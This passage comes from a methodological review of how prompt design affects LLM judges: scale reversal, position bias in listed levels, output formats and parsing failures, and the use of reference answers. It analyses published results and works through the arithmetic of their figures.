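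The effect may differ in size for judges that write text. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that typed decision models were more biased than 2026 LLM judges on the same prompts. Text-writing models have had the problem too. In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (2023), even with step-by-step reasoning, only ChatGPT and GPT-4 beat random guessing when the meanings of the labels were flipped, and three other model families did worse than chance.

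Reversing the rating scale seems to change Gemma-4-31B's standard, not just make the task harder. A harder task should make judges less repeatable and less accurate. Kim and colleagues checked repeatability for GPT-4o-mini on part of SummEval, and it fell from 90.2% on the ordinary scale to 86.6% on the reversed one. Using the average of the two as the baseline lowers the deficit only from 25.2 to 23.4 points. The ordinary scale isn't always more accurate, however. For Gemma on RewardBench, their figures imply that the average of two reversed scores picked the better response 2.65 points more often than the average of two ordinary scores. On SummEval, the reversed scale was slightly worse for the same judge.

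Two details of the prompts complicate the result. The printed prompts, which use the ordinary scale, tell the judge to reserve the top score of 5 for answers with almost no flaws. That line contradicts a reversed scale unless it was rewritten, and the paper does not print the wording used for the reversed scale. On BiGGen Bench, swapping the score descriptions also moves the best one to the top of the list, so the edit changes order as well as direction. Reordering alone changed nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's scores on that benchmark before any correction, so order could explain a good part of the deficit.

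Reversing the rating scale is a good test of whether a judge follows the written definitions. Few people would make 1 the best score when rewriting a prompt, so the test gives a poor estimate of how much an ordinary rewrite would change a score.

### The position of a level or a criterion

In an ordinary prompt that lists the levels from 1 to 5, a judge that gives mostly 4s will pick the fourth line most often, whether or not it prefers that position. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects with balanced rotation. For a five-point scale, it uses ten orders. Five start from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and repeatedly move the first level to the end, giving 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 and so on. The other five do the same from 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Every level then appears exactly twice in every position, so a judge that always answered 4 would choose each position 20%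 of the time.

Six open-weight judges scored texts from four datasets in this way. On SummEval, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first level listed 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma-3-27B chose the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Xu and colleagues also fitted a model in which the pull of level ℓ at position s, for item i, is

γ_iℓ + β_ℓ + α_s

Here γ is how well the description fits the text, β is a general preference for that level, and α is the effect of position. The standard deviation of α across positions is 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B. Raising α by 0.72 roughly doubles the odds of choosing a level (e^0.72 ≈ 2.05).

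Changing the prompt or the settings did not remove the bias. Telling the judge to ignore the order had no effect, nor did raising the temperature from 0 to 1. Writing the levels as prose instead of a list made the bias about a fifth stronger, while adding worked examples of both extremes cut it by a third. The number of levels mattered more. Five of the six judges were least biased with three or five levels and more biased with two or nine.

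A similar bias appears when models answer survey questions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the response scale and converted the answers back, and the models' average answers differed from those on the original scale by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Order effects in human surveys are generally modest.

When one prompt asks for several scores, the order of the criteria also matters. Xu and colleagues rotated the four criteria in SummEval and the six in HANNA, a dataset of stories. Position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap in a criterion's score between its best and worst positions averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points, depending on the judge and dataset, and reached 0.80 for Qwen3.5-9B. These judges wrote all their scores in one reply without explanations, so earlier scores may have influenced later ones. An evaluator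 can avoid the problem by asking about one criterion per call.

Adjusting the scores after judging may also reduce these shifts. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), methods that did this with GPT-4o-mini had smaller shifts in results than methods that relied directly on the rubric text when the criteria were reversed in order or the rubric was reworded.

### Does averaging over scales improve agreement with people?

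Averaging scores over different orders or directions of the scale reduces the influence of any one layout, but the evidence that it brings scores closer to human ratings is mixed. Kim and colleagues averaged each ordinary score with the converted score from the reversed scale. The average correlated better with human ratings than a single ordinary score did in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark, with gains of 0.003 to 0.040. On the three benchmarks with a known better answer, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations, and nine of those gains had intervals above zero.

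But averaging two calls usually beats one call whatever the prompt, if only because half-points break ties. A fairer test compares the mixed average, of one ordinary and one reversed score, with the average of two scores in the same direction. Kim and colleagues did this for the four open-weight judges on all five benchmarks. The mixed average was not clearly better than both same-direction averages in any of the 20 combinations. For Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, it beat the average of two ordinary scores by 2.84 points but the average of two reversed scores by only 0.19, so most of the gain came from using the reversed scale rather than from mixing directions.

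A simple model helps explain why removing a bias can leave agreement unchanged. Suppose a judge's preference for the number 4 pulls every score a fraction w of the way towards it. If s is the score the text deserves, the results on the original scale are

- ordinary direction: (1 − w)s + 4w
- reversed direction, converted back: (1 − w)s + 2w
- average of the two: (1 − w)s + 3w

The average is no longer biased towards good or bad scores, although it pulls scores towards the middle. All three formulas rank the texts in the same order, so their rank correlation with human ratings is identical. Real judges are less consistent than these formulas, and their errors in the two directions may not cancel out.

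Xu and colleagues compared ten rotated orders with ten calls in the usual order, at temperature zero. The table shows the gain in correlation with human ratings, and an asterisk marks gains whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Judge | Spread of position effect (α) | Gain on HANNA | Gain on SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.15 | 0.021 | 0.018* |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.23 | −0.009 | 0.050* |
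| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.26 | 0.076* | 0.011 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.40 | 0.075* | 0.083* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.52 | −0.004 | 0.035* |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.72 | 0.070* | 0.027* |

Rotation helped in eight of the 12 cases and never clearly hurt. Xu and colleagues conclude that it helps judges with a strong position bias, but the table supports this only loosely, since Qwen3.5-9B gained more on SummEval than Gemma-3-27B did. Rotation probably also helps by separating texts that would otherwise tie. Ten calls with the same prompt at temperature zero return nearly the same whole number each time, while ten different orders produce an average with decimals. A higher temperature had a similar effect on Qwen3.5-9B, increasing its correlation on HANNA from 0.22 to 0.31 without reducing its position bias.

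Balancing the orders exactly mattered little. In 10 of the 12 cases, ten random orders did about as well as the ten rotations. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the full gain.

Rotation also changed which of four candidate answers came first on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of those changes must be broken ties, because four answers scored on a five-point scale will often share the top score. When they do, the judge's score alone doesn't determine which answer is picked as the best.

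## Do the system prompt, layout and output format matter?

Much of a judge's prompt template assigns it a role, separates the parts of the prompt and sets the output format, rather than describing what makes an answer good. The output format can matter most, because a reply that the parser cannot read yields no verdict. Headings and delimiters had a much smaller effect in the one test that changed only them.

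### Roles, message placement and warnings about bias

Many templates begin by telling the model to act as an impartial judge. Testing whether that line affects verdicts requires sending the same items with and without it and repeating each call. None of the experiments below does this, so they don't show whether a persona matters.

They also leave open whether instructions work better in the system message or the user message. Developers intend the system message to take priority. But the model processes both messages and the text under judgment in a single context, as Padolsey points out in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an essay for the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. Any part of that context could therefore affect how the model follows its instructions.

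There is some evidence about another common line, the warning against position bias. The judge template in *TrustJudge* (2025) includes "Avoid any position biases", much like the 2023 MT-Bench template. Padolsey tested such warnings together with different labels for the two options. Across eight models, judges chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. Changing the labels to (A) and (B) could move that share by 5 to 10 points or more, and abstract labels such as ID_123 reduced the bias by 4 to 7 points.

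With the labels (A) and (B), telling the judge to avoid position bias increased its preference for the second option by more than 5 points. In one set-up that had been more balanced, the judge chose A only 26.6% of the time after a similar warning. The same instruction had different effects with other labels.

Padolsey gives no sample sizes and tested models that are no longer current, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tests show that a warning can backfire, but not how often. An evaluator can check a particular judge by running the swap test with and without the warning.

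Padolsey also changed the template and the order of the categories in classification tasks. Some models gave the same ambiguous item a different label almost every time. Ambiguous items are also the most likely to change label when the evaluator repeats the same prompt, and Padolsey reports no baseline for repeated calls.

### Length and detail of the instructions

According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, Thakur and colleagues compared 13 judges with human graders in 2024 and found that the judges were sensitive to prompt length and complexity. Longer prompts usually contain more guidance, so the effect of length is hard to isolate. For example, the detailed prompts that made Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges less lenient also added principles and worked examples.

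The format test in *AgentJudgeBench* has the same problem. The benchmark contains 3,808 records in which a model must choose software tools and call them in the right order. A program scores four aspects of each answer by comparing it with a known solution, and the judge scores the same aspects as 0, 0.5 or 1. Alignment on one aspect is

100 × (1 − |program's score − judge's score|)

so a judge that gives 1 where the program gives 0.5 gets 50.

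The structured prompt contained a rubric for each aspect and asked for the scores in JSON, while the other prompt was a one-sentence, free-form instruction. When Qwen3-32B judged the output of Llama-3.3-70B, alignment was 4.8 to 6.5 points higher with the structured prompt, depending on the difficulty of the queries. When QwQ-32B judged SmolLM3-3B, alignment with the structured prompt was 3.9 points higher on easy queries and 2.4 points higher on medium ones, but 0.8 points lower on hard ones.

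Both the judge and the judged model changed between the two pairings, so the results do not show which change made the difference. The effects of the JSON format and the added rubric also cannot be separated. The results do show that evaluators cannot assume a prompt format that helps one judge will help another as much, or at all.

A single sentence in the prompt can also affect some judged models more than others. The standard prompt told the judge to give full marks by default when it had no known solution. The researchers changed this default to 0.5 and averaged six judges' results on hard queries.

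| Model being judged | Program's average score for the model | Points of alignment gained with the 0.5 default |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.5% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 0.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 5.6 |

Full marks are usually correct for a model that is usually right, so the generous default probably gave SmolLM3-3B more unearned credit. Accuracy doesn't explain the whole pattern, though, because GPT-5.4's alignment rose by only half a point even though it scored lower than Llama-3.1-8B.

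Extra instructions do not always fix a judge's errors. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) asked three models to rate a system's decisions about whether two database entries described the same thing. One prompt had eight steps and told the judge to rely on the evidence alone, while another gave almost no guidance. Both showed the judge the system's decision. The chance that a correct decision outscored an incorrect one ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, where guessing would give 0.5. Step-by-step instructions did not solve the problem.

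### Headings, delimiters and blank lines

*Second-Order Response Laws* has the cleanest test of layout, in which Feng and colleagues changed only headings and delimiters. They called each of the four judges 2,400 times, four times for every combination of item, template and answer order.

The last column below shows the results on the *JudgeSense* scale. Each value is the sum of the prompt and interaction components, multiplied by K/(K − 1), which is 1.2 for six templates.

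| Judge | Prompt component | Interaction component | Order component | Agreement lost to layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.001 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.047 | 0.015 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.088 | 0.021 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.110 | 0.042 |

Changing the layout lowered Gemma's agreement by about 4 points, close to the average drop from rewording on the *JudgeSense* preference task. It had almost no effect on GPT-OSS's agreement. The order of the answers mattered more than layout for every judge.

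Without the correction for repeated calls, Qwen would have looked more sensitive to layout than Gemma (0.025 against 0.019), but Gemma has the larger corrected prompt component. An evaluator who compared layouts with too few repeats could therefore pick the wrong judge as more stable.

The layout of the judged text varies too, since models space and indent their answers differently. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) changed the answers but not the template in *Judge Reliability Harness*, a testing tool from the research organisation RAND. They added or removed blank lines, inserted extra spaces within lines, or indented lines. They also paraphrased the answers and resubmitted unchanged copies. The table gives the average share of expected verdicts from four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

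| Benchmark | Three layout tests | Paraphrased text | Unchanged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade (essays, scored 1 to 6) | 35%, 53%, 40% | 60% | 38% |
| HarmBench (harmful content, yes or no) | 62%, 55%, 50% | 72% | 68% |
| FORTRESS (security risks, yes or no) | 73%, 83%, 80% | 58% | 83% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes reduce reliability more than wording changes do. The averages for Persuade and HarmBench fit that conclusion, but the FORTRESS averages contradict it. The results for unchanged text weaken it further, because the judges scored only 38% on Persuade when nothing had changed. That is about the same as in the layout tests, so layout may have had no effect there.

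Each test also used only about ten items, so one changed verdict moves a judge's score by about 10 points and the average of four judges by about 2.5. The best hint of a real layout effect is on HarmBench, where all three layout scores are below the score for unchanged text, but the sample is too small to establish it.

### Which verdicts the template allows

A template may offer two verdicts or ten, with or without a tie option. The tie option could well matter, because without it a judge with no preference still has to pick a response, and its position bias may determine which one. None of these studies tests the same judge on the same pairs with and without a tie option.

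Merging a judge's scores afterwards doesn't show how it would have scored with fewer options. *AgentJudgeBench* converted its three-level scores to two levels, which raised GPT-OSS-20B from fifth place to first among six judges. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.03. But the conversion always changed a score of 0.5 to match the program's score, so every 0.5 counted as correct. GPT-OSS-20B gave 0.5 in 26.5% of its verdicts and gained 13 points. If the prompt had offered only 0 and 1, some of those verdicts would presumably have been wrong.

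Padolsey changed the answer options in the prompt. One item received an average sexism score of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 3.17 on a scale from A to E, on which A meant high sexism. Because A is also the best grade at school, judges may have answered A when they found no problem, and so recorded the most severe score.

### Explaining before or after the verdict

A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. To isolate the effect of order, a researcher has to swap the two parts without removing either. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) does this in one prompt, which puts the verdict first but keeps the same two JSON fields and all other instructions.

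Other experiments change or remove what the judge writes before its verdict. In the 2025 study that swapped 1,120 pairs of answers, Feng and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the layout test) had judges write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair. This made the verdicts substantially more consistent, but the benefit may come from keeping the criteria fixed rather than from writing before judging.

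In *AgentJudgeBench*, turning off QwQ-32B's reasoning never changed its average alignment by more than 0.3 points in 24 comparisons. But the judge still wrote a one-sentence justification for each score. The test also compared only averages, which can hide changes in individual scores.

A judge's explanation doesn't always match its verdict, either. In early tests on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, Dev and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning often contradicted the score it returned. They replaced it with Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have the problem.

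### When the parser cannot read the reply

Format can change a result without changing the judge's judgment, because the parser matches only certain strings. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a parser that searched each reply for CORRECT. Since INCORRECT contains CORRECT, the parser recorded every wrong answer as right, so a small model scored 100% on a trivia test. The researchers noticed the error because they had read some of the wrong answers.

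Sometimes the judge fails to follow the format instruction. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) asked judges to end their answer with the name of the winning party in a legal case. Occasionally a judge copied the placeholder text, "{party 1} or {party 2}", as its last line.

These failures can affect most of a judge's replies. In one test by Feng and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 40 pairs from each of two benchmarks, with the same 24 templates, parser and limit of 512 tokens per reply. On LLMBar, 0.94% of its replies were invalid. On JudgeBench, 81.74% were invalid and 56.35% hit the token limit. JudgeBench tests whether answers are correct, so Haiku may have begun to work through the problems instead of giving the short verdict the parser required.

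The table shows how much the treatment of invalid replies affects accuracy on JudgeBench. The last column is the share of correct verdicts divided by the share of readable verdicts.

| Judge | Invalid replies | Accuracy, invalid counted as wrong | Accuracy, invalid dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.74% | 11.2% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.02% | 53.1% | 59.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
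| Gemma4-31B-IT | 1.04% | 64.1% | 64.8% |

Haiku scores 42 points below Qwen if invalid replies count as wrong, and slightly above it if they are dropped. Neither figure is a good measure of how well Haiku judges, because the first mostly measures whether it followed the format within the token limit, and the second covers only the 18% of calls where it did, which may have been the easier ones.

Replies that can't be parsed can also look like bias. On the preference task in *JudgeSense*, about 43% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies were malformed, and it answered A only 4.5% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute the low share to parsing failures rather than a preference for B. They reported no corrected score for the model because their API credit had run out after 44 of 260 prompts.

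### Dropping, retrying or counting as losses

Suppose a judge compares model X with a baseline on 50 short questions and 50 long ones. The parser can read 45 of the judge's replies on the short questions, and X wins 27 of those. It can read only 15 on the long questions, and X wins 6 of those. These results can give four different win rates, depending on how the unreadable replies are handled.

| Treatment of the 40 unreadable replies | Calculation | Win rate of X |
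|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 33 / 60 | 55% |
| Count each as half a win | (33 + 20) / 100 | 53% |
| Retry until readable | (27/45 + 6/15) / 2 | 50% |
| Count each as a loss for X | 33 / 100 | 33% |

Dropping unreadable replies gives the short questions three times the weight of the long ones. Retrying restores equal weight. The 50% figure assumes that X would win the same share of the retried comparisons. Retrying also takes more calls, an average of 3.3 per verdict for a judge whose replies are readable 30% of the time. At temperature zero, a retry will usually return the same unreadable reply.

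Some pipelines have no deliberate rule for handling malformed replies. The pipeline in *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) logs each one as an error and moves on to the next item, effectively dropping it.

Measures of consistency also depend on how a study counts invalid replies. Feng and colleagues treat an invalid reply as a fourth kind of verdict, so two invalid replies agree. *JudgeSense* always counts an invalid reply as a disagreement. If 80% of a judge's replies are invalid and the calls are independent, both replies in a pair will be invalid 64% of the time and valid 4% of the time. The judge's repeat agreement is therefore at least 0.64 under the first rule and at most 0.04 under the second.

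How a study handles unreadable judgments matters much less when they are rare. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the parser could read 94.2% of 52,500 judgments. Counting the rest as positive, counting them as negative or dropping them changed the error rate by less than 0.02 for five of seven judges and by at most 0.061 for the other two.

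Evaluators can prevent most parsing failures by making the model's output follow a schema, a fixed list of fields and permitted values. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 24% of one judge's free-text verdicts failed to parse, compared with almost none of another's. With a schema, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge and benchmark. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that at least 99.99% of replies were valid JSON across 486,620 grading calls.

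A schema can change the verdict if it forces the judge to answer before explaining its reasoning. Suppose a judge would begin its reply with an explanation 50% of the time, with A 30% of the time and with B 20% of the time. If the schema allows only A or B as the first token, the probability of A becomes 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and that of B becomes 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. But the replies that would have begun with an explanation might mostly have ended in B. Putting an explanation field before the verdict field avoids this, provided the token limit leaves room for both.

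A judge can return valid JSON that contains no verdict. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found judges that returned correctly formed but empty replies, and the rate of such failures varied with language and prompting strategy. Checking that a reply parses doesn't catch these failures, so a program also has to check that the verdict field contains a permitted value.

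## What does a reference answer change, and does its placement matter?

Adding a reference answer changes many verdicts, and when a question has one right answer, most of those changes are corrections. The benefit is smaller on open-ended questions, where it depends heavily on whether the prompt explains how to use the reference. There is little evidence on whether the reference's placement in the prompt matters.

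Studies of reference answers often make several edits to the judge's prompt at once. The table shows four of these edits separately, using an invented template for grading an answer to a word problem from 1 to 5.

| Edit | Change to the template |
|---|---|
| Add a reference | Reference answer: The train arrives at 14:20. |
| Explain its use | Give a 1 to any answer with a different arrival time. |
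| Attach a score | The reference answer earns a 5. |
| Move it | The reference comes after the answer to grade, not before it. |

Adding a reference answer, or explaining how to use it, may correct a verdict. Attaching a score to the reference shows the judge what an answer at that level looks like, but may also pull the judge's other scores towards that score. Moving the reference within the prompt adds no information, so a verdict that changes with the reference's position has the same kind of defect as position bias.

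### Questions with one right answer

Zheng and colleagues introduced reference-guided grading in 2023, after they noticed that GPT-4 could solve some mathematics problems when asked separately but, as a judge, was misled by the answers in the prompt. They tested three prompts on ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt, in 6 with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 3 with a prompt that included a reference answer.

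Ten questions are too few to show that the reference answers worked better than step-by-step reasoning. The improvement probably came from GPT-4 solving each problem before the candidates' answers could mislead it. It didn't come from outside knowledge, because GPT-4 wrote the references itself.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test. It has 1,000 reasoning questions with known answers, each paired with one correct and one incorrect model answer. At least two people labelled every model answer. Twelve judges marked the model answers with and without the reference answer. The table gives the accuracy of six of the judges.

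| Judge | Without reference | With reference | Points lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78.90% | 95.80% | 16.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.75% | 94.00% | 18.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.00% | 83.25% | 8.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.10% | 81.10% | 19.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.35% | 60.95% | 5.60 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.50% | 44.15% | −0.35 |

Eleven of the 12 judges scored between 5.6 and 19 points lower without the reference. The exception, Llama-3.2-1B, scored below the 50% expected from guessing both with and without it.

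These accuracies also limit how many verdicts the reference can have changed. Let c be the share of verdicts it corrected and s the share it spoiled. With two labels,

share of verdicts changed = c + s

gain in accuracy = c − s

The reference raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 16.9 points. With the reference, the judge was wrong on 4.2% of answers, so at most 4.2% of its verdicts changed from right to wrong and at most 21.1% from wrong to right. The reference therefore changed between 16.9% and 25.3% of verdicts. At least 83% of those changes were corrections, whereas a paraphrase of the prompt that changed as many verdicts would be a serious problem.

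The task explains much of the gain. In *VerifyBench*, the judge decides whether an answer agrees with a known one, so without the reference it has to solve the problem instead of comparing two answers. The prompt without a reference was also worded differently, which may have contributed to the gain.

Some answers remain hard to judge even with a reference. Yan and colleagues built a harder set of 1,000 answers on which five strong judges had split three to two. Since 709 of the answers were wrong, a judge that rejected every answer would score 70.9%. With the reference, GPT-4o, which was not one of the five, scored 72.6%, and the best judge scored 87.9%.

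### Telling the judge how to use the reference

On open-ended questions, a reference made little difference to judges' accuracy unless the prompt explained how to use it. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open-weight judges on 1,385 pairs of answers with human preferences. (This is a different team from the one that tested position bias.) GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote the references. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and the table gives their average accuracy.

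| Prompt | Without reference | With reference | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LLMBar, with little guidance | 72.3% | 74.0% | 1.7 |
| From HREF, with some guidance | 72.5% | 74.8% | 2.3 |
| New prompt, with explicit guidance | 73.7% | 79.1% | 5.4 |

The new prompt describes the reference as correct and tells the judge to check facts against it. It also asks how closely each answer matches the reference and discourages material beyond it. Shi and colleagues report a gain of 6.8 points, but 1.4 of those points come from other changes in wording, because they compare the new prompt with LLMBar's prompt without a reference.

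The source of the reference mattered less than the instructions. Judges using the LLMBar prompt reached 73.3% with references they wrote themselves and 74.0% with references written by GPT-4o.

Weak judges gained the most. The reference in the new prompt raised Mistral-7B from 61.2% to 69.6%, but Llama-3.1-70B only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Qwen-2.5-14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%, although the paper's text says that every judge improved.

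A strong judge can do worse if it follows the reference too closely. GPT-4o was 86.8% accurate without a reference and 87.6% accurate with its own references under the new prompt. Its accuracy with those references fell to 84.6% when the prompt told it to choose the answer more similar to the reference. A judge following that instruction can penalise a good answer for taking a different approach. The two largest open-weight judges also lost 1.6 points on MT-Bench with the new prompt, but that is only about three pairs in 200.

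References also raised average agreement between two judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. Accuracy also rose here, but higher agreement alone would be weak evidence of improvement, because judges could agree by following the same mistake in a reference.

Models fine-tuned as judges may need training examples that include references. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) fine-tuned open models on GPT-4's verdicts. Judges trained without references did poorly when the prompt contained one, as did judges trained with references when the prompt had none. Training on a mixture of both reduced the problem.

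### Attaching a score to the reference

Li and colleagues added a reference answer and told the judge that it earned a 5. This changed 35.4% to 48.6% of scores, depending on the judge and dataset. They also tested reordering and relabelling the rating scale, and the reference answer changed more scores than these did in 39 of 40 comparisons. The exception was Qwen3-8B on BiGGen Bench, where the reference answer changed 36.5% of scores and listing the levels from 5 to 1 changed more.

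Some of the changes were also larger. When GPT-4o's scores on FLASK changed, they moved by an average of 1.6 points with the reference, compared with 1.2 points with the levels listed from 5 to 1.

Li and colleagues report that full-mark references gave some of the best correlations with human scores on both datasets that had them, even though adding a reference changed more scores than most other edits in the study. A large share of changed scores therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an edit is harmful. Two sets of the study's GPT-4o results suggest how large the improvement was.

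| GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores | BiGGen Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0.567 | 0.553 |
| Full-mark reference, majority of three calls | 0.605 | 0.634 |

The majority vote may explain some of the gain. But reordering or relabelling the scale never raised GPT-4o's correlation by more than 0.028 on these datasets, so the edit that changed the most scores probably also improved them the most. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores also changed for most samples when it had a reference. They attribute this to differences between the reference and the model's existing knowledge, so the number of changed scores is again a poor measure of harm.

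Li and colleagues added the reference and its score together to a baseline that had neither, so their results don't show what the score contributed.

References with lower marks had a clearer drawback. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote answers to fit the descriptions of scores 1 to 4, and the researchers included these answers and their marks in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B then tended to give scores close to the reference's mark. Either the mark or the reference's poor quality could have caused this. An evaluator could test which by showing the same text with different marks and with no mark.

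### A scored example as an anchor

A scored example can also come from a different question, so that it doesn't reveal the right answer to the current one. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested whether such an example would make a judge use the scale more consistently. GPT-5.4 scored four answers from 1 to 10 for each of 1,753 questions. It got a question right only if it gave the correct answer the highest score, with no tie.

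The prompt included an answer to another question and the score that GPT-5.4 had given it in an earlier call. The table shows the judge's accuracy with different examples.

| Example in the prompt | One call | Average of eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One good and one bad answer | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Answer from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

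With one call, the examples added between 0.7 and 2.1 points, no more than the baseline's 2.1-point margin of error. With eight calls, they made almost no difference. One sentence of criteria for the category added 3.0 points with one call and 2.1 with eight.

This test can't detect a general shift in scores. If an example lowered all four scores by a point, the same answer would still win, but fewer answers might pass a fixed cut-off. Li and colleagues began their study after seeing that adding one example of a 4-point response to a judge for a financial advice assistant had changed the scores of unrelated responses.

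### Wrong and incomplete references

A wrong reference can lead a judge to reject correct answers. Suppose half the answers to be marked are correct and the judge always follows the reference. When the reference is wrong, the judge rejects every correct answer and accepts only incorrect answers that contain the same mistake, so its accuracy on those questions is at most 50%.

If a share w of references is wrong, a judge with Qwen3-32B's accuracy on *VerifyBench* would score

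0.958(1 − w) + 0.5w

This accuracy stays above the accuracy without references, 0.789, until w reaches about 0.37, so references can help on average even when many are wrong. But the remaining errors fall on particular questions, where the judge marks every correct answer wrong, and repeating the call would not reveal them.

References from weak models did no harm on average in the tests by Shi and colleagues. Across four datasets, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.2% without a reference, 83.4% with references from the much smaller Tulu-2-7B, and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o. These figures don't show what happened on the questions that Tulu-2-7B got wrong.

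Shi and colleagues also corrected some faulty references by having an expert revise those for 23 questions that GPT-4o had misjudged. The expert did not see the candidate answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on the full set of 319 questions rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, a gain of about five questions. Because GPT-4o had got all 23 wrong, almost any change in its verdicts on them would have looked like an improvement. But three other judges, whose errors were not used to choose the questions, also gained 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points.

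Changing the reference can also change which style of answer a judge prefers. Zhu and colleagues present this as an advantage, because an evaluator can adapt the judge to a new purpose without retraining it. But a reference with an unusual style or emphasis could also lead the judge to favour answers that share it.

Even a correct reference may show only one of several valid answers. Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected lists of correct values because the order differed from the reference, and also rejected unsimplified algebraic expressions that were equivalent to it. GPT-4o's accuracy was 94.8% on numerical answers overall but 87.1% on those with several values. It was 90.2% on expressions overall and 78.1% on equations.

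Several references could help with this, depending on how the judge uses them. Shi and colleagues ran the judge separately with references from different models and took a majority vote, which raised average accuracy on four datasets from 78.2% to 78.9%. Two prompts that each contained three references scored 76.2% and 74.8%, but their instructions also differed.

Judges also make mistakes when the reference is right. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, asked judges to mark short answers to 400 trivia questions. (The position-bias study by Shi, Ma and colleagues has the same title.) Some judges rejected answers that matched a reference word for word. Others, notably Llama-2-70B, often accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as answers to questions that called for a name or a fact. The researchers suggest that these judges may have marked one of the references instead of the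 answer.

The better judges often accepted incomplete answers. For example, if the reference named the Tudor monarchs in full, an answer with "Edward" instead of "Edward VI" should have failed. GPT-4 Turbo rejected only 33.9% of these incomplete answers, and Llama-3-70B rejected 23.3%.

### Reordering and moving references

Thakur and colleagues also tested the order of references. Each trivia question had a list of accepted answers, which they shuffled into three orders, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The larger judges' verdicts stayed the same, while most of the smaller judges were less consistent. An answer was more likely to pass if the reference it matched came early in the list.

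In one example, the answer to a question about what Aberdeen is known as was "Granite City". Llama-2-7B marked it correct with one order of the reference answers and incorrect with another, although both lists contained that exact answer. The study counted a judge as consistent on a question only if all three verdicts matched. It did not separate the effect of order from variation between identical calls, and the judges it tested are now old.

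None of the studies cited here changes the reference's position while keeping the prompt's wording fixed. Shi and colleagues compared prompts that place the reference differently. The explicit prompt puts it between the question and the two answers, the similarity prompt puts it before the question, and the HREF prompt puts it after both answers. Average accuracy was 79.1%, 77.7% and 74.8% respectively, but the prompts' instructions also differ so much that these figures don't show whether placement matters.

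The placement of a reference answer could matter, because the reference can affect how the model processes the answer being judged only if the reference comes first. The effect may be small, since the model has both in its context when it writes its verdict. An evaluator can measure the effect for a particular judge by moving only the reference and comparing how much the verdicts change with how much they vary when the original prompt is repeated.

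## Would a differently worded judge reproduce the same evaluation result?

A reworded judge often reproduces a system's average score while changing many of the verdicts behind it. Whether it also reproduces a ranking depends mostly on how close the systems are. "The same result" can therefore mean three things:

- **Item level:** each item gets the same verdict.
- **Average level:** the system gets the same mean score or win rate.
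- **Ranking level:** the systems finish in the same order.

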